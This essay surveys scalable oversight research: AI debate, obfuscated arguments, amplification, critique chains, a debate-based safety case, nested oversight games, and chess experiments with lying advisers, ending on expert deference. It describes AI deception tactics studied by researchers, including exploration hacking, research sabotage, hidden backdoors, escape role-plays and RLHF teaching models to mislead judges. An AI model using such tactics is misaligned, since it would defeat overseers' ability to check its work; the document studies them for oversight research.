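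Holland and colleagues studied this in a mathematical model in which the proposer reports a probability at each step and the critic can challenge it. The judge has to tolerate small inaccuracies, so the proposer can shade every report slightly and still win. They proved that the information the proposer conveys this way about an unrelated matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A critic can limit this by comparing reports over several rounds to expose small errors in the same direction, but this gives the judge more work.

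### What a debate could add to an engine's line

Chess players already have something close to a debate between machines. When Sadler and Giddins had Stockfish and Dragon play out a disputed position, each engine tried to refute the other, and the rules of chess decided the winner. Anyone who doubts an engine's line can enter another move and see the reply. If the question is whether a move wins or draws, a debate in words would add little beyond suggesting which moves to examine.

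That choice could still be useful when there is no short line. Engine games suggested that Alekhine's six-point plan against Znosko-Borovsky did not force a win, but a list of drawn games doesn't show why. In a debate, the proposer would have to name the moment when White's position is lost, and the critic would answer with a particular defence. If the proposer then had to name a different moment, a reader could see that the plan had no decisive point. An engine's line shows only the moves the engine rates best, which may not include the ones the reader is wondering about.

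A debate could also address claims that aren't about perfect play. If the question were whether Morphy's rook sacrifice against Bird was sensible, one system could produce the defence and the other could show how many natural-looking moves lose. But the judge would have to weigh these points without a checkmate or a final score to settle the question. That leaves more room for judge hacking, and Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on such questions.

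Debate would help less with mistakes that both machines make. If both misjudge loops, as KataGo and other strong Go programs did, the critic won't object to the mistake. The value of a thick position in Go would also be hard to debate, because it comes from many small advantages spread over the board. A critic could show that any one of them is worth very little without showing that the total is small.

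Carro and colleagues' judges knew little about their topics and couldn't test what they read. A grandmaster could play through every line that two engines offered and might notice when one engine's claims were false. Experiments in which human advisers, some of them lying, recommend moves to weaker chess players are closer to the grandmaster's situation, because the judge has a board and knows the rules.

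## Breaking a verdict into parts a person can check

In a debate, the judge follows one disputed thread of an argument. In other forms of recursive oversight, a person can split a hard judgement into easier questions for AI systems to answer, or use one AI system to help judge another.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called iterated amplification. It starts with a person, an untrained AI system and a supply of questions, many of them too hard for the person to answer alone.

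1. The person takes a question and asks the AI system several easier ones that would help to answer it.
2. The system answers these, and the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Developers train the system to give that final answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the improved system as a helper.

At first the system's answers are random, so it can learn only what the person already knows. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, and it learns those next. Eventually, the system can answer hard questions by itself.

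For example, a person comparing two designs for a city's public transport might ask which would be more useful, which would cost more and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction costs and maintenance costs, and estimating construction costs splits into finding similar projects and working out how each design differs from them. The person still has to decide how much each answer matters.

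Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems. In one, the system had to work out where an item ends up after someone repeats the same shuffle of 64 items many times. To find the result of 40 shuffles, it could find the result of 20 and then apply another 20. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a problem, while learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. But a short program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems well.

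When asked whether an expert was wrong, the finished system also gives only a verdict, without breaking it into parts. It was trained only on the questions and final answers, and may reach those answers in a completely different way from the process that produced them. The person asking has to trust the training or split the question again.

### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed using AI assistants to help people judge work. A new system attempts a hard task, and an assistant already trained on easier tasks helps a person rate the result. A reward model learns to predict the person's ratings, and the new system learns to produce work that the reward model scores highly. Once trained, the new system can help people judge even harder work.

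Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel for every rating would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing the book.

The assistants have to cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether the ending makes sense, training gives the new system no incentive to write a sensible one. Leike and colleagues suggest having another AI system look for aspects that the person left out. They leave open whether mistakes would grow from one system to the next. For example, an assistant that overlooks plot holes could help train a novel-writing system that leaves them in, and that system might later help to judge other work.

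### Critiques, and critiques of critiques

An AI system can also help by pointing out a particular flaw. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. Given a text, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, the model wrote a criticism that a person could check against the text. People found about 50 percent more flaws with this help. The tests also suggested that a model could detect a flaw without being able to describe it, which would leave a person with no criticism to check.

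A critique can be wrong too, so someone has to judge it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether this gets easier at each level. They recruited 32 graduates and gave them multiple-choice questions. One person read two other people's answers, with their reasoning, and wrote a critique that ended in an answer of its own. Another person did the same with two critiques, and so on. These were the results on 64 school mathematics questions:

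| Stage | Average accuracy | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 66.3% | 85.9% |
| Critique | 82.5% | 88.3% |
| Critique of critiques | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| One level further | 93.8% | 93.8% |

Comparing the results with votes accounts for the extra work at the later stages. Someone at the last stage relies on two answers, two critiques and two critiques of critiques, which makes seven pieces of work including their own. A vote among seven separate answers takes about the same effort and already scores 85.9 percent, so about 20 of the 27 points gained between the first and last stages could have come from asking more people. The other 8 points are a difference of five questions.

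Results were mixed when people judged an AI system's work. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 43.8 percent alone, and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 63.3 percent. People scored 68.8 percent after reading the model's answers, 70.3 percent after also reading its critiques, and 65.6 percent after reading its critiques of those critiques. Most of the improvement came from seeing the answers, and the later changes are small enough to be due to chance.

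Models mostly failed to improve their answers by criticising themselves. On questions it found difficult, the smaller Qwen2.5-14B chose the right answer 55.5 percent of the time when it saw one right and one wrong answer. When both answers were wrong, it found the right one only 1.1 percent of the time. These models are old, and current ones may do much better. But a critic that mostly repeats what the previous answers agree on adds very little, even with many levels of criticism.

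### Splitting a verdict on a chess opening

Suppose a chess engine's verdict is that an opening called the Damiano Defence is bad for Black. Both sides begin by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares. White attacks Black's pawn with a knight, and Black defends it by moving another pawn to f6. The knight takes the pawn on e5 anyway.

A beginner could split the verdict as in amplification, starting with what happens if Black takes the knight. White's queen then gives check from h5, and Black has only two legal replies. If Black blocks with a pawn on g6, the queen takes the pawn on e5, giving check and attacking the rook on h8, so Black loses the rook. If the king moves forward instead, White takes the same pawn with check and drives it into the open. Those lines are longer, but many of Black's moves are forced, and a patient beginner can play through them.

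If Black leaves the knight alone and moves the queen to e7, White's knight retreats to f3, Black's queen takes the pawn on e4 with check, and White blocks with a bishop on e2. Each side has then lost one pawn. White is still better but has no short line that wins anything.

The beginner can ask why the opening is bad. White can gain time by attacking the queen with a knight on c3. By moving from f7 to f6, Black's pawn has taken the best square for Black's own knight and weakened the king's protection. Anyone can confirm these facts by looking at the board, but good openings have drawbacks too, and the list doesn't show that these drawbacks are enough to make the opening bad. To weigh them together, the beginner has to ask how well White does from this position, which is the original question again, a few moves later in the game.

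An engine's answer to that question is a score, with no list of reasons. Human experts also have difficulty listing their reasons. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on their experiments, Barnes and Christiano distinguish what someone knows through step-by-step reasoning from what they have learned by seeing many examples. They think experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in many answers without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check.

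### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Splitting can also fail when every part looks easy to check. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that something is wrong but neither can find the mistake.

Their recipe is easiest to see in logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks another statement, A, which is about as likely to be true as false and which neither side can settle, and then asserts two things:

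1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two statements is false. It is the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The honest debater knows that F is false, and so that one of the two statements is false, but can't say which. The dishonest debater then splits each of them in the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false.

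A judge who checks one statement at random has about one chance in 1,000 of finding the mistake, and would have to check 512 to have an even chance. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound, so the judge sees nearly the same thing in both cases.

The debate about how many primes there are below 1,000 avoided this because the critic could count the primes in each half and identify which count was wrong. Barnes and Christiano give an example where the critic can't find the false claim this way. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime without finding its factors. If a debater claims that it has no factors in the lower part of the range of possible factors and none in the upper part, the honest side would have to find a factor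 to know which claim to attack.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this particular trick. But as far as they could tell, they could build a false argument that looked just like an honest one for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is unclear how often such arguments would work against a new opponent.

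Amplification has the same weakness. A person might split a question into parts that the AI system can't answer reliably, and that split could look just like a good one unless someone checked the whole tree. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for a single mistake, or robust enough that only many mistakes would overturn it.

### Prover-estimator debate

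*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, only gives probabilities.

1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into parts, and the estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be true together.
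3. The prover picks one part and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They split that part in the same way, and continue until a part is simple enough for a person to judge.

Each of the estimator's earlier probabilities is compared with what its later probabilities for the smaller parts imply, and its last probability is compared with the person's verdict. The difference is the estimator's error. The prover gains the size of that error if it correctly said whether the probability was too high or too low, and loses the same amount if it was wrong.

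Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can say that each part is 90 percent likely to be true and that the whole claim is certainly false. These figures are consistent, because it is certain that one of the ten is false. If the prover picks a part and says that 90 percent is too low, it will be right nine times in ten and gain 0.1 each time. The other time it will lose 0.9. On average it gains

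0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

In an ordinary debate, the honest side would have had to guess the false part and would have failed nine times in ten.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two main results. First, an honest prover earns at least a certain reward on average, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer all the questions that come up and its argument is stable in a sense explained below. Second, for any prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by how often the prover is right. Against that estimator, a prover that is right half the time can expect little more than half the minimum.

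The estimator needs only a limited amount of computing compared with the prover, but the limit rises steeply with the number of parts in each split. It includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts, which is 128 for two parts and more than 10 billion for ten. The proof also builds the estimator using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

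### Stable arguments

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. With 60 studies, that is 40 in favour and 20 against, and ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. This makes ρ equal to 4. If each study has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20 percent chance of changing.

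If an argument has 1,000 steps and needs all of them, ρ is 1,000. Even if each step has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, the formula gives a limit of 100 percent, which provides no assurance. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

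When an argument isn't stable, the estimator can defeat it whether it is true or false. The judge isn't fooled, but an honest prover loses if its only argument is long and unstable. Barnes and Christiano asked how to tell such honest arguments from dishonest ones, and this protocol rejects both. It therefore protects people from obfuscated arguments, but the problem remains for recursive methods in general. How much this limitation matters depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which nobody has measured.

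Mathematical proofs are usually fragile, because a single false step can ruin them, but a computer can check them in full. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using formal proofs for mathematical parts and their own protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. Goldberg's chess analysis was fragile, because one rook move refuted it. A judgement that rests on many small advantages might be more stable, but the protocol also needs a rule for combining the parts into a conclusion. Nobody has a rule for how much a badly placed pawn and an exposed queen are worth together in the Damiano Defence.

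### What debate would need to make an AI system safe

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

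1. Training has made the system so good at debate that neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. A system that debates this well gives wrong answers only a small fraction of the time.
3. That fraction stays small in use, because the developer keeps training the system through debates about its work.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with that many errors.

The first claim fails if the system deliberately avoids trying some strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking and don't yet know how to rule it out. The second claim requires a protocol that works even against obfuscated arguments, and people whose judgements of the smallest parts are usually right.

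The fourth claim depends on the setting. A system that gets 1 percent of 10,000 decisions wrong makes 100 errors. The company might tolerate 100 poor choices of experiment, but not one faked result that leads it to release a dangerous system. UK AISI, the government institute where Buhl and colleagues work, proposes an extra check on finished research papers, which is to hold several debates about each paper and use it only if it passes them all. This helps only if the debates don't all miss the same kind of fake.

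The sketch leaves out questions that involve value judgements, so it wouldn't cover advice on whether to cap rents. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues didn't think anyone could yet make a strong argument of this kind, even for technical research.

### Chains of overseers

If an AI system is too strong for people to oversee directly, they could use a trusted system to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

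They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with a guard and an opponent who tries to get past it. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, and estimated how skill at each role rises with general ability. From this they calculated the chance of successfully overseeing a system rated 400 points above the trusted one, using the best number of steps:

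| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who guessed would be right half the time. As the overseen system gets stronger, success in Debate settles at about that 50 percent, while in the other games it generally falls further.

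Extra steps can help because each guard faces a smaller gap, but every step has to succeed. Suppose guards in a game have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Against a system 400 points stronger, a single guard wins half the time. With an intermediate system halfway between them, each guard has a 200-point advantage and wins 76 percent of the time, so both win 58 percent of the time. With three steps, the chance that every guard wins drops to 56 percent. If guards have no advantage over equally able opponents, a single guard wins 9 percent of the time, and two guards both win less than 6 percent of the time.

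It therefore matters which side benefits more from greater ability. In Debate, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from greater ability than guards did, mostly because stronger attackers wrote more backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

Engels and colleagues calculated the chances for a whole chain of overseers from single games, without running such a chain. They assumed that the steps were independent, but a mistake at one step could make later mistakes more or less likely. The opponents were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and a model trained to get past its guard might succeed more often.

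## Chess players advised by experts who may be lying

Engels and colleagues had language models play both the guard and the opponent, but chess makes it easy to give a person the guard's role. A weak player gets advice from much stronger players, some of whom secretly want the player to lose, and has to decide which advice to follow. People who rely on an AI system that knows more than they do and may have other aims are in a similar position, though they may not learn the outcome as a chess player does.

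### The chess oracle

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by sending messages. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed that people practise on oracles that only give chess advice. Before the game, the player receives at random either a friendly oracle, whose advice is meant to help the player win, or a hostile one, whose advice is meant to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one they have. Both kinds play far better than the player or the opponent.

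The player can ignore the advice, always follow it, or judge it move by move. Miller and colleagues want the odds to be bad enough that a player who always follows the advice wins fewer games than one who always ignores it. Suppose 40 percent of oracles are friendly, and a player wins 50 percent of games alone, 90 percent when following a friendly oracle and 10 percent when following a hostile one. Always following the advice then wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42 percent of games. A player who could tell at once which oracle they had would follow the friendly ones, ignore the others and win 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 66 percent. A real player's score between 50 and 66 percent would measure how well they can judge advice from someone stronger.

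A player in a hopeless position has so little to lose that even advice from a probably hostile oracle is worth trying. Miller and colleagues therefore suggest recording the player's estimated chance of winning alongside each decision. They also suggest having the player choose a move before hearing the advice, then allowing only that move or one the oracle recommends. This would show when the advice changed the player's mind.

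They would use machine learning to create the oracles. The player would also be a program at first, because training takes millions of games, but people could take over later. They most want to learn how high the chance of a friendly oracle must be before the player listens at all. A threshold of 40 percent would be worse news than one of 20 percent.

The proposal has many variants. The oracle might send one move, several moves or moves with reasons, and the player might be able to ask questions. The player might receive several recommendations each turn, most of them from the hostile oracle, or listen to the two oracles debate. A hostile oracle might have an unrelated aim, such as getting the opponent's queen captured. Miller and colleagues published the design without playing any games.

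### Why a liar might give good advice

A friendly oracle would like to prove that it is friendly, but a hostile one can send any message that a friendly one can. Miller and colleagues use a game about doors to explain when proof is possible. The player opens two doors, one after the other, and the oracle recommends a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small one, and the rest hide nothing.

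Suppose the prizes are worth 10 and 1. A friendly oracle recommends the great prize first. A hostile oracle has no reason to, since it would let the player win 10 to gain trust that it could use only to keep the player from winning 1. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the second recommendation.

Now suppose one door hides a trap that takes 100 from the player, but only if they open it second. A hostile oracle would let the player win 10 first to set up that loss, so finding the great prize no longer shows that the oracle is friendly.

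Chess is more like the version with the trap, because an adviser can recommend 20 good moves and then one that loses the game. So an adviser's track record is weaker evidence when the adviser may be hostile. But a hostile adviser takes a risk by waiting, because after enough good moves the player may be able to win without more help.

### Two games of Deception Chess

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, suggested trying something similar with people. A chess player would get advice from three experts, two of them lying. Zane, a member of the online forum LessWrong, organised the games under the name Deception Chess, but there were only two.

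| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated very roughly 850 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | One honest, two lying, all roughly 1550 | One honest, two lying, all roughly 1900 on Chess.com |
| Opponent | A program, perhaps 1250 | A program, officially 1400 on Chess.com |
| Time limit | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

The ratings for the first game are Zane's estimates on the US Chess Federation's scale, which is stricter than Chess.com's. By the Elo formula, Alex alone would have scored about 9 points in 100 games against the program, and one of his advisers would have scored about 85. Alex's win suggests that the advice helped, although the program also played unusually badly and gave away pawns.

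In *Deception Chess* (2023), Zane, the honest adviser in the first game, goes through the moves the advisers argued about. White's first big mistake was a pawn advance on move 17, which Adam Yedidia, one of the liars, had recommended. Zane had looked at two replies that were good for White but missed the one Black played, and so didn't object.

On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, wanted to put the queen on d5. The other liar, aphyer, also thought this was the best move and so tried to talk Alex out of it, warning that the queen could get trapped there and that Zane was probably plotting to help Black. Alex chose a quieter queen move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped and that Alex's move was best, so aphyer had accidentally prevented a possibly losing mistake.

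On move 30, Zane recommended a sacrifice that seemed to lead to a simple win. Everyone found the sacrifice suspicious, so Alex played something else and won anyway. Miller and colleagues had expected this difficulty, because a friendly adviser needs good moves that also look good to the player, and the best moves sometimes look strange.

Alex mostly compared the suggested moves with each other rather than trying to work out who was lying. He found this much easier than thinking of good moves himself, and he could tell he was playing better than usual. But when the game ended, he was 70 percent confident that aphyer was the honest adviser. aphyer had planned to give almost entirely honest advice and betray him late in the game, as a hostile oracle would in the game with the trap, but the program collapsed too soon. aphyer thinks the plan would quite likely have worked with 15 more moves.

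In the second game, Max was still learning to read chess notation, and at least once he played a different move from the one his advisers meant. He lost the game on move 22. White's queen was attacking his queen, and his knight could take a rook. Blake, one of the liars, told him to take the rook, but Conor, the honest adviser, insisted that this was a horrible blunder. Max was worried about the time, so he took the rook immediately, and White took his queen. He could have exchanged queens first and taken the rook a move later.

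White's next move proved Conor right, so even a beginner could have checked this verdict with a little more time. Although Max lost, he said afterwards that he was sure Blake had been lying, and once Zane told him there had been a second liar, he identified that one too, with 90 percent confidence. Alex, who won, had not known whom to trust.

Zane found it worrying that the liars did better when the gap in skill was wider. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two with Max, so they argued from general principles, which made it harder for Conor to justify good moves. This is a plausible reason for the loss, but the games also differed in the opponent, the advisers and how well the player understood chess notation.

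### Choosing between two moves

Even lying advisers give mostly honest advice over a full game, so the game tests the player's judgement only a few times. Willis (2023), in *AI debate*, instead gave readers two difficult positions and wrote both sides of an argument between imaginary AI systems about the best move in each.

In the first position, AI A recommended moving Black's queen to c5, while AI B recommended exchanging queens. Of five readers who gave a preference, three chose the exchange, the weaker move. These three included the two strongest players, rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation and 1900 on Chess.com. One of the two who chose correctly relied partly on a guess that Willis had used a computer to find the less natural move. Willis conceded that the two moves were too close in strength for a good test, because both left Black with the better position.

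The other reader who got it right was wary of AI B because it had ignored one of White's ways to recapture. A reader called nem, rated about 1450, also relied on an omission but got it wrong. AI A, the honest adviser, had left out a strong bishop move that nem had found, so nem stopped trusting it. Honest advisers leave things out too, because they make mistakes or don't have room for everything.

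In the second position, readers could question the two AIs before choosing. AI C recommended that White advance a pawn one square, to h3, and AI D recommended two, to h4. White's evaluation is about +2 after h3 and about −2 after h4, so the choice mattered much more than in the first position. After several rounds of questions, nem chose h4 with 75 percent confidence.

AI D had argued that if Black answered h4 by capturing a pawn on g4, White could win material with a forced series of moves. That was true, but Black would end up with the better position. nem asked about other replies but never asked AI C about this one, although AI C had said that the same series of moves, after a different first move, left Black slightly better. When nem checked with Stockfish afterwards, it was still unclear after six moves why Black was winning.

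Willis thinks asking AI C about the capture would have exposed the disagreement. But nem would have had to think of the question, because the AIs answered only the reader, not each other. In a formal debate, AI C could have attacked AI D's claim without being asked.

Offering a choice between two moves also rules out a trick that a liar could use. Land, a FIDE Master, points out that a liar can recommend a weak move by comparing it with even weaker ones and never mentioning the strong one. The liar could do this without saying anything false. Land sometimes offers students three moves and asks which is best. They choose one and explain why, and miss a fourth move that gives checkmate at once.

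### Attempts at a larger test

Zane planned to follow the two games with separate puzzles and anonymous advisers, so that players couldn't judge an adviser by how earlier advice had turned out. *Suggestions for chess puzzles* asks for positions where one move is clearly best and preferably decides the game. Advisers rated about 2000 should almost always find the move, and the player should have no chance of finding it alone. Most positions should depend on strategy, because players can often check a tactical solution themselves. Land proposed a similar format in January 2024, in which some rounds might have no liars. Neither plan seems to have produced results. One reader suggested automating the whole experiment with language models that consult chess programs of different strengths, which would allow thousands of games.

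People have chosen well between stronger advisers that weren't trying to trick them. *Playing Chess With the Devil* describes people who picked between the moves of several chess programs and beat those same programs playing alone. It adds that some of these people were far from master strength and would have lost quickly to a program on a phone. A lying adviser, however, would have chosen its mistakes to fool them.

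### Whether confusion spoils the test

After the second game, Zane wrote that the short time limit and Max's trouble with notation made the game a less accurate model of the real problem. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who rely on advanced AI will also be confused and short of time, and that good advisers should expect such mistakes and help to prevent them. The reader also thought it would be worth knowing if an honest adviser didn't dare to suggest a break to explain the notation, for fear of looking suspicious.

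Another reader, Bezzi, accepted the point about time but not the one about notation, because a beginner who keeps playing the wrong move by accident would lose even if every adviser were honest. Bezzi compared this to giving a hard programming job to a grandmother who has never written any code. The first reader replied that people today may understand how to make a superintelligent AI safe about as well as the grandmother understands programming, and that her attempt would be an even better experiment than chess. Zane agreed with Bezzi, because people in the real situation would at least know what they were trying to achieve.

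Both sides could learn what they want to know if similar beginners played some games with three honest advisers and others with one honest adviser and two liars. Nobody has run this comparison. Suppose the beginners won 60 percent of the games with only honest advisers and 20 percent of the games with liars. The lies would account for the drop of 40 percentage points, while confusion and everything else that goes wrong under honest advice would account for the 40 percent of games lost without liars. Repeating the comparison with players who know the notation would show whether confusion also makes lies more effective.

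### One bad move

Bezzi also objected that in chess nearly every legal move is terrible, so the player has to find one of the few that aren't. The first reader thought reality was like that too. Some of it is, but in many jobs a single mistake does less damage. Suppose a liar recommends five moves during a game, any of which would lose it, and the player has an 80 percent chance of rejecting each one. The player rejects all five in only 0.8^5, or about 33 percent, of games. A manager who rejects 80 percent of an adviser's bad ideas for experiments wastes some money on the other 20 percent but can still finish the project.

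Two losses like Max's would therefore be weak evidence about whether people can get useful research from an untrustworthy AI system, though they would be more relevant to an irreversible decision.

Chess is also easier than many real problems, because people can try out advice before they take it. One reader pointed out that the advisers could play whole games against each other from the current position, and the player could copy whoever won most often. Liars could then win only by finding good moves. Zane ruled this out, because nobody can fully test a plan for controlling advanced AI before using it. But the rule is hard to enforce, because when one adviser says that a queen move wins and another answers with the bishop move that stops it, they have already started to play the game out.

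## When to defer to a judge that cannot be checked

Max learned just one move later that Conor had been right about the rook. Someone who accepts an AI system's advice on a rent cap or a research plan may never learn whether it was good, so they need some other reason to trust it. Philosophers worked on this problem long before AI systems gave advice, because patients face it with doctors and clients with lawyers.

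### Goldman's problem

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice can't judge the question directly, but Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that may still help:

1. the arguments the experts give
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and licences
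4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

A layperson who has to choose between Capablanca's admirers and Stockfish probably can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound, but Goldman thinks they may notice that one side answers every objection and the other doesn't. An engine is easy to test this way, since anyone can enter another move and see its reply. A language model's argument is usually prose, and the model can write a fluent answer to an objection whether or not the answer is good.

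Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, so the agreement of a thousand followers adds nothing to the guru's opinion. Copies of one AI system add nothing for the same reason, and different systems may add little if they share mistakes, as the Go programs did with loops.

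Appraisals are harder to get for a machine judge because the appraisers are weaker than the machine. Grandmasters can still vouch for Stockfish because they have seen it refute their analysis with lines they could follow. But when a language model judges research proposals, the people appraising it are researchers like those whose judgement is in question, so TASTE could not have identified a model with better judgement than theirs.

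An expert's interests can bias their judgement. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company, for example, may recommend its drug too often. Stockfish has no stake in Capablanca's reputation, but a company that sells an AI adviser gains when customers trust the adviser, and the company's training methods may favour answers that people like.

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence of which expert to trust. Few people can check an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. Stockfish has an excellent record at chess. But a record is good evidence only about similar questions. KataGo's accuracy on Go endgames fell from 98.3 to 73.6 percent when the positions got harder.

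So the layperson has good reason to side with Stockfish about Capablanca's game without understanding any of the moves. The answers to the same five questions give much less reason to defer to a language model that recommends a rent cap. Its arguments may be persuasive, but its record on similar decisions is short and hard to score, and other models that agree with it may have learned from much the same text.

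### Letting a verdict replace your own reasons

If the evidence does favour the machine judge, an expert who disagrees with it could either weigh its verdict alongside their own reasons or set those reasons aside and accept it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended the second approach for practical authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He argued that an authority is legitimate if people act on the reasons that apply to them better by following its instructions than by deciding for themselves. Its instructions then replace some of those reasons instead of adding to them, which Raz called pre-emption. Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that if people are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working the question out themselves, the authority's belief should replace their other reasons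 for and against believing it.

In the earlier example, an expert is right on 80 of 100 questions and a machine judge is right on 95. The machine is right on 19 of the 23 questions where they disagree. An expert who always defers scores 95, and one who never defers scores 80. Overruling the machine helps only if the expert is right more than half the times they do it. If they overrule it five times and are right three times, they score 96. If they pick the five at random from the 23, they will probably be right about once and score about 92.

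This is a strong argument for deferring by default, but the expert who scored 96 did better than the one who always deferred. That expert had to keep their own reasons and know when those reasons were unusually good. For example, a beginner who sees a king shuffling safely in and out of a corner has an unusually good reason to reject an engine's claim that the other side is winning.

Jennifer Lackey raises a related objection to pre-emption. If an authority's word replaces all my own reasons, I have no basis for noticing when it says something outrageous. Lackey would treat experts as advisers and weigh their opinions alongside all the other evidence. Defenders of pre-emption can answer that an outrageous verdict is evidence that the source isn't an authority on that question. That seems right, but it means people still need their own judgement to decide when to defer.

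Christoph Jäger has objected that a good authority should also help people understand. This matters less to a patient who only wants the right diagnosis than to a doctor who must treat the next patient without help.

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an authority. In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate they are. They think a person who uses such a system well can, together with it, form an expert. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Hauswald considers the objection that authorities pass on their beliefs through testimony, which a system without beliefs or intentions couldn't do. He replies that other accounts of authority could include machines.

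For someone deciding whether to accept a verdict, the judge's accuracy matters more than what the judge is called. But Ferrario and colleagues' point matters in practice, because a human expert who understands a subject can often tell when a case is strange. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 90 percent even as its opponent closed in on a loop of its stones.

### What the training rewards

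Chess and Go engines are built to win games, not to persuade people. KataGo, a Go engine, learned from the results of games it played against itself, and the developers of Stockfish, a chess engine, keep a change if it wins more games. An engine that preferred moves that only looked good to people would lose to one that preferred good moves. When engines are wrong, as they are about chess fortresses, the cause isn't that they were trained to please people.

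Developers train language models partly on human approval. In the usual method, people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model trained on their choices scores the language model's answers during training. If people prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, this training makes confident wrong answers more common.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models on human approval without telling them to mislead anyone. They then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. The training made people more likely to approve of the answers but did not make the answers more accurate. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percent more often on the reading questions and about 18 percent more often on the programming problems.

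Irving has described a similar problem in Go. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that runs a podcast, he disagreed with the host's suggestion that superhuman Go programs had caused no trouble of this kind. He said that a program trained only to beat an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a stronger one. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, noticed the same thing in his own play after too many games against weak opponents.

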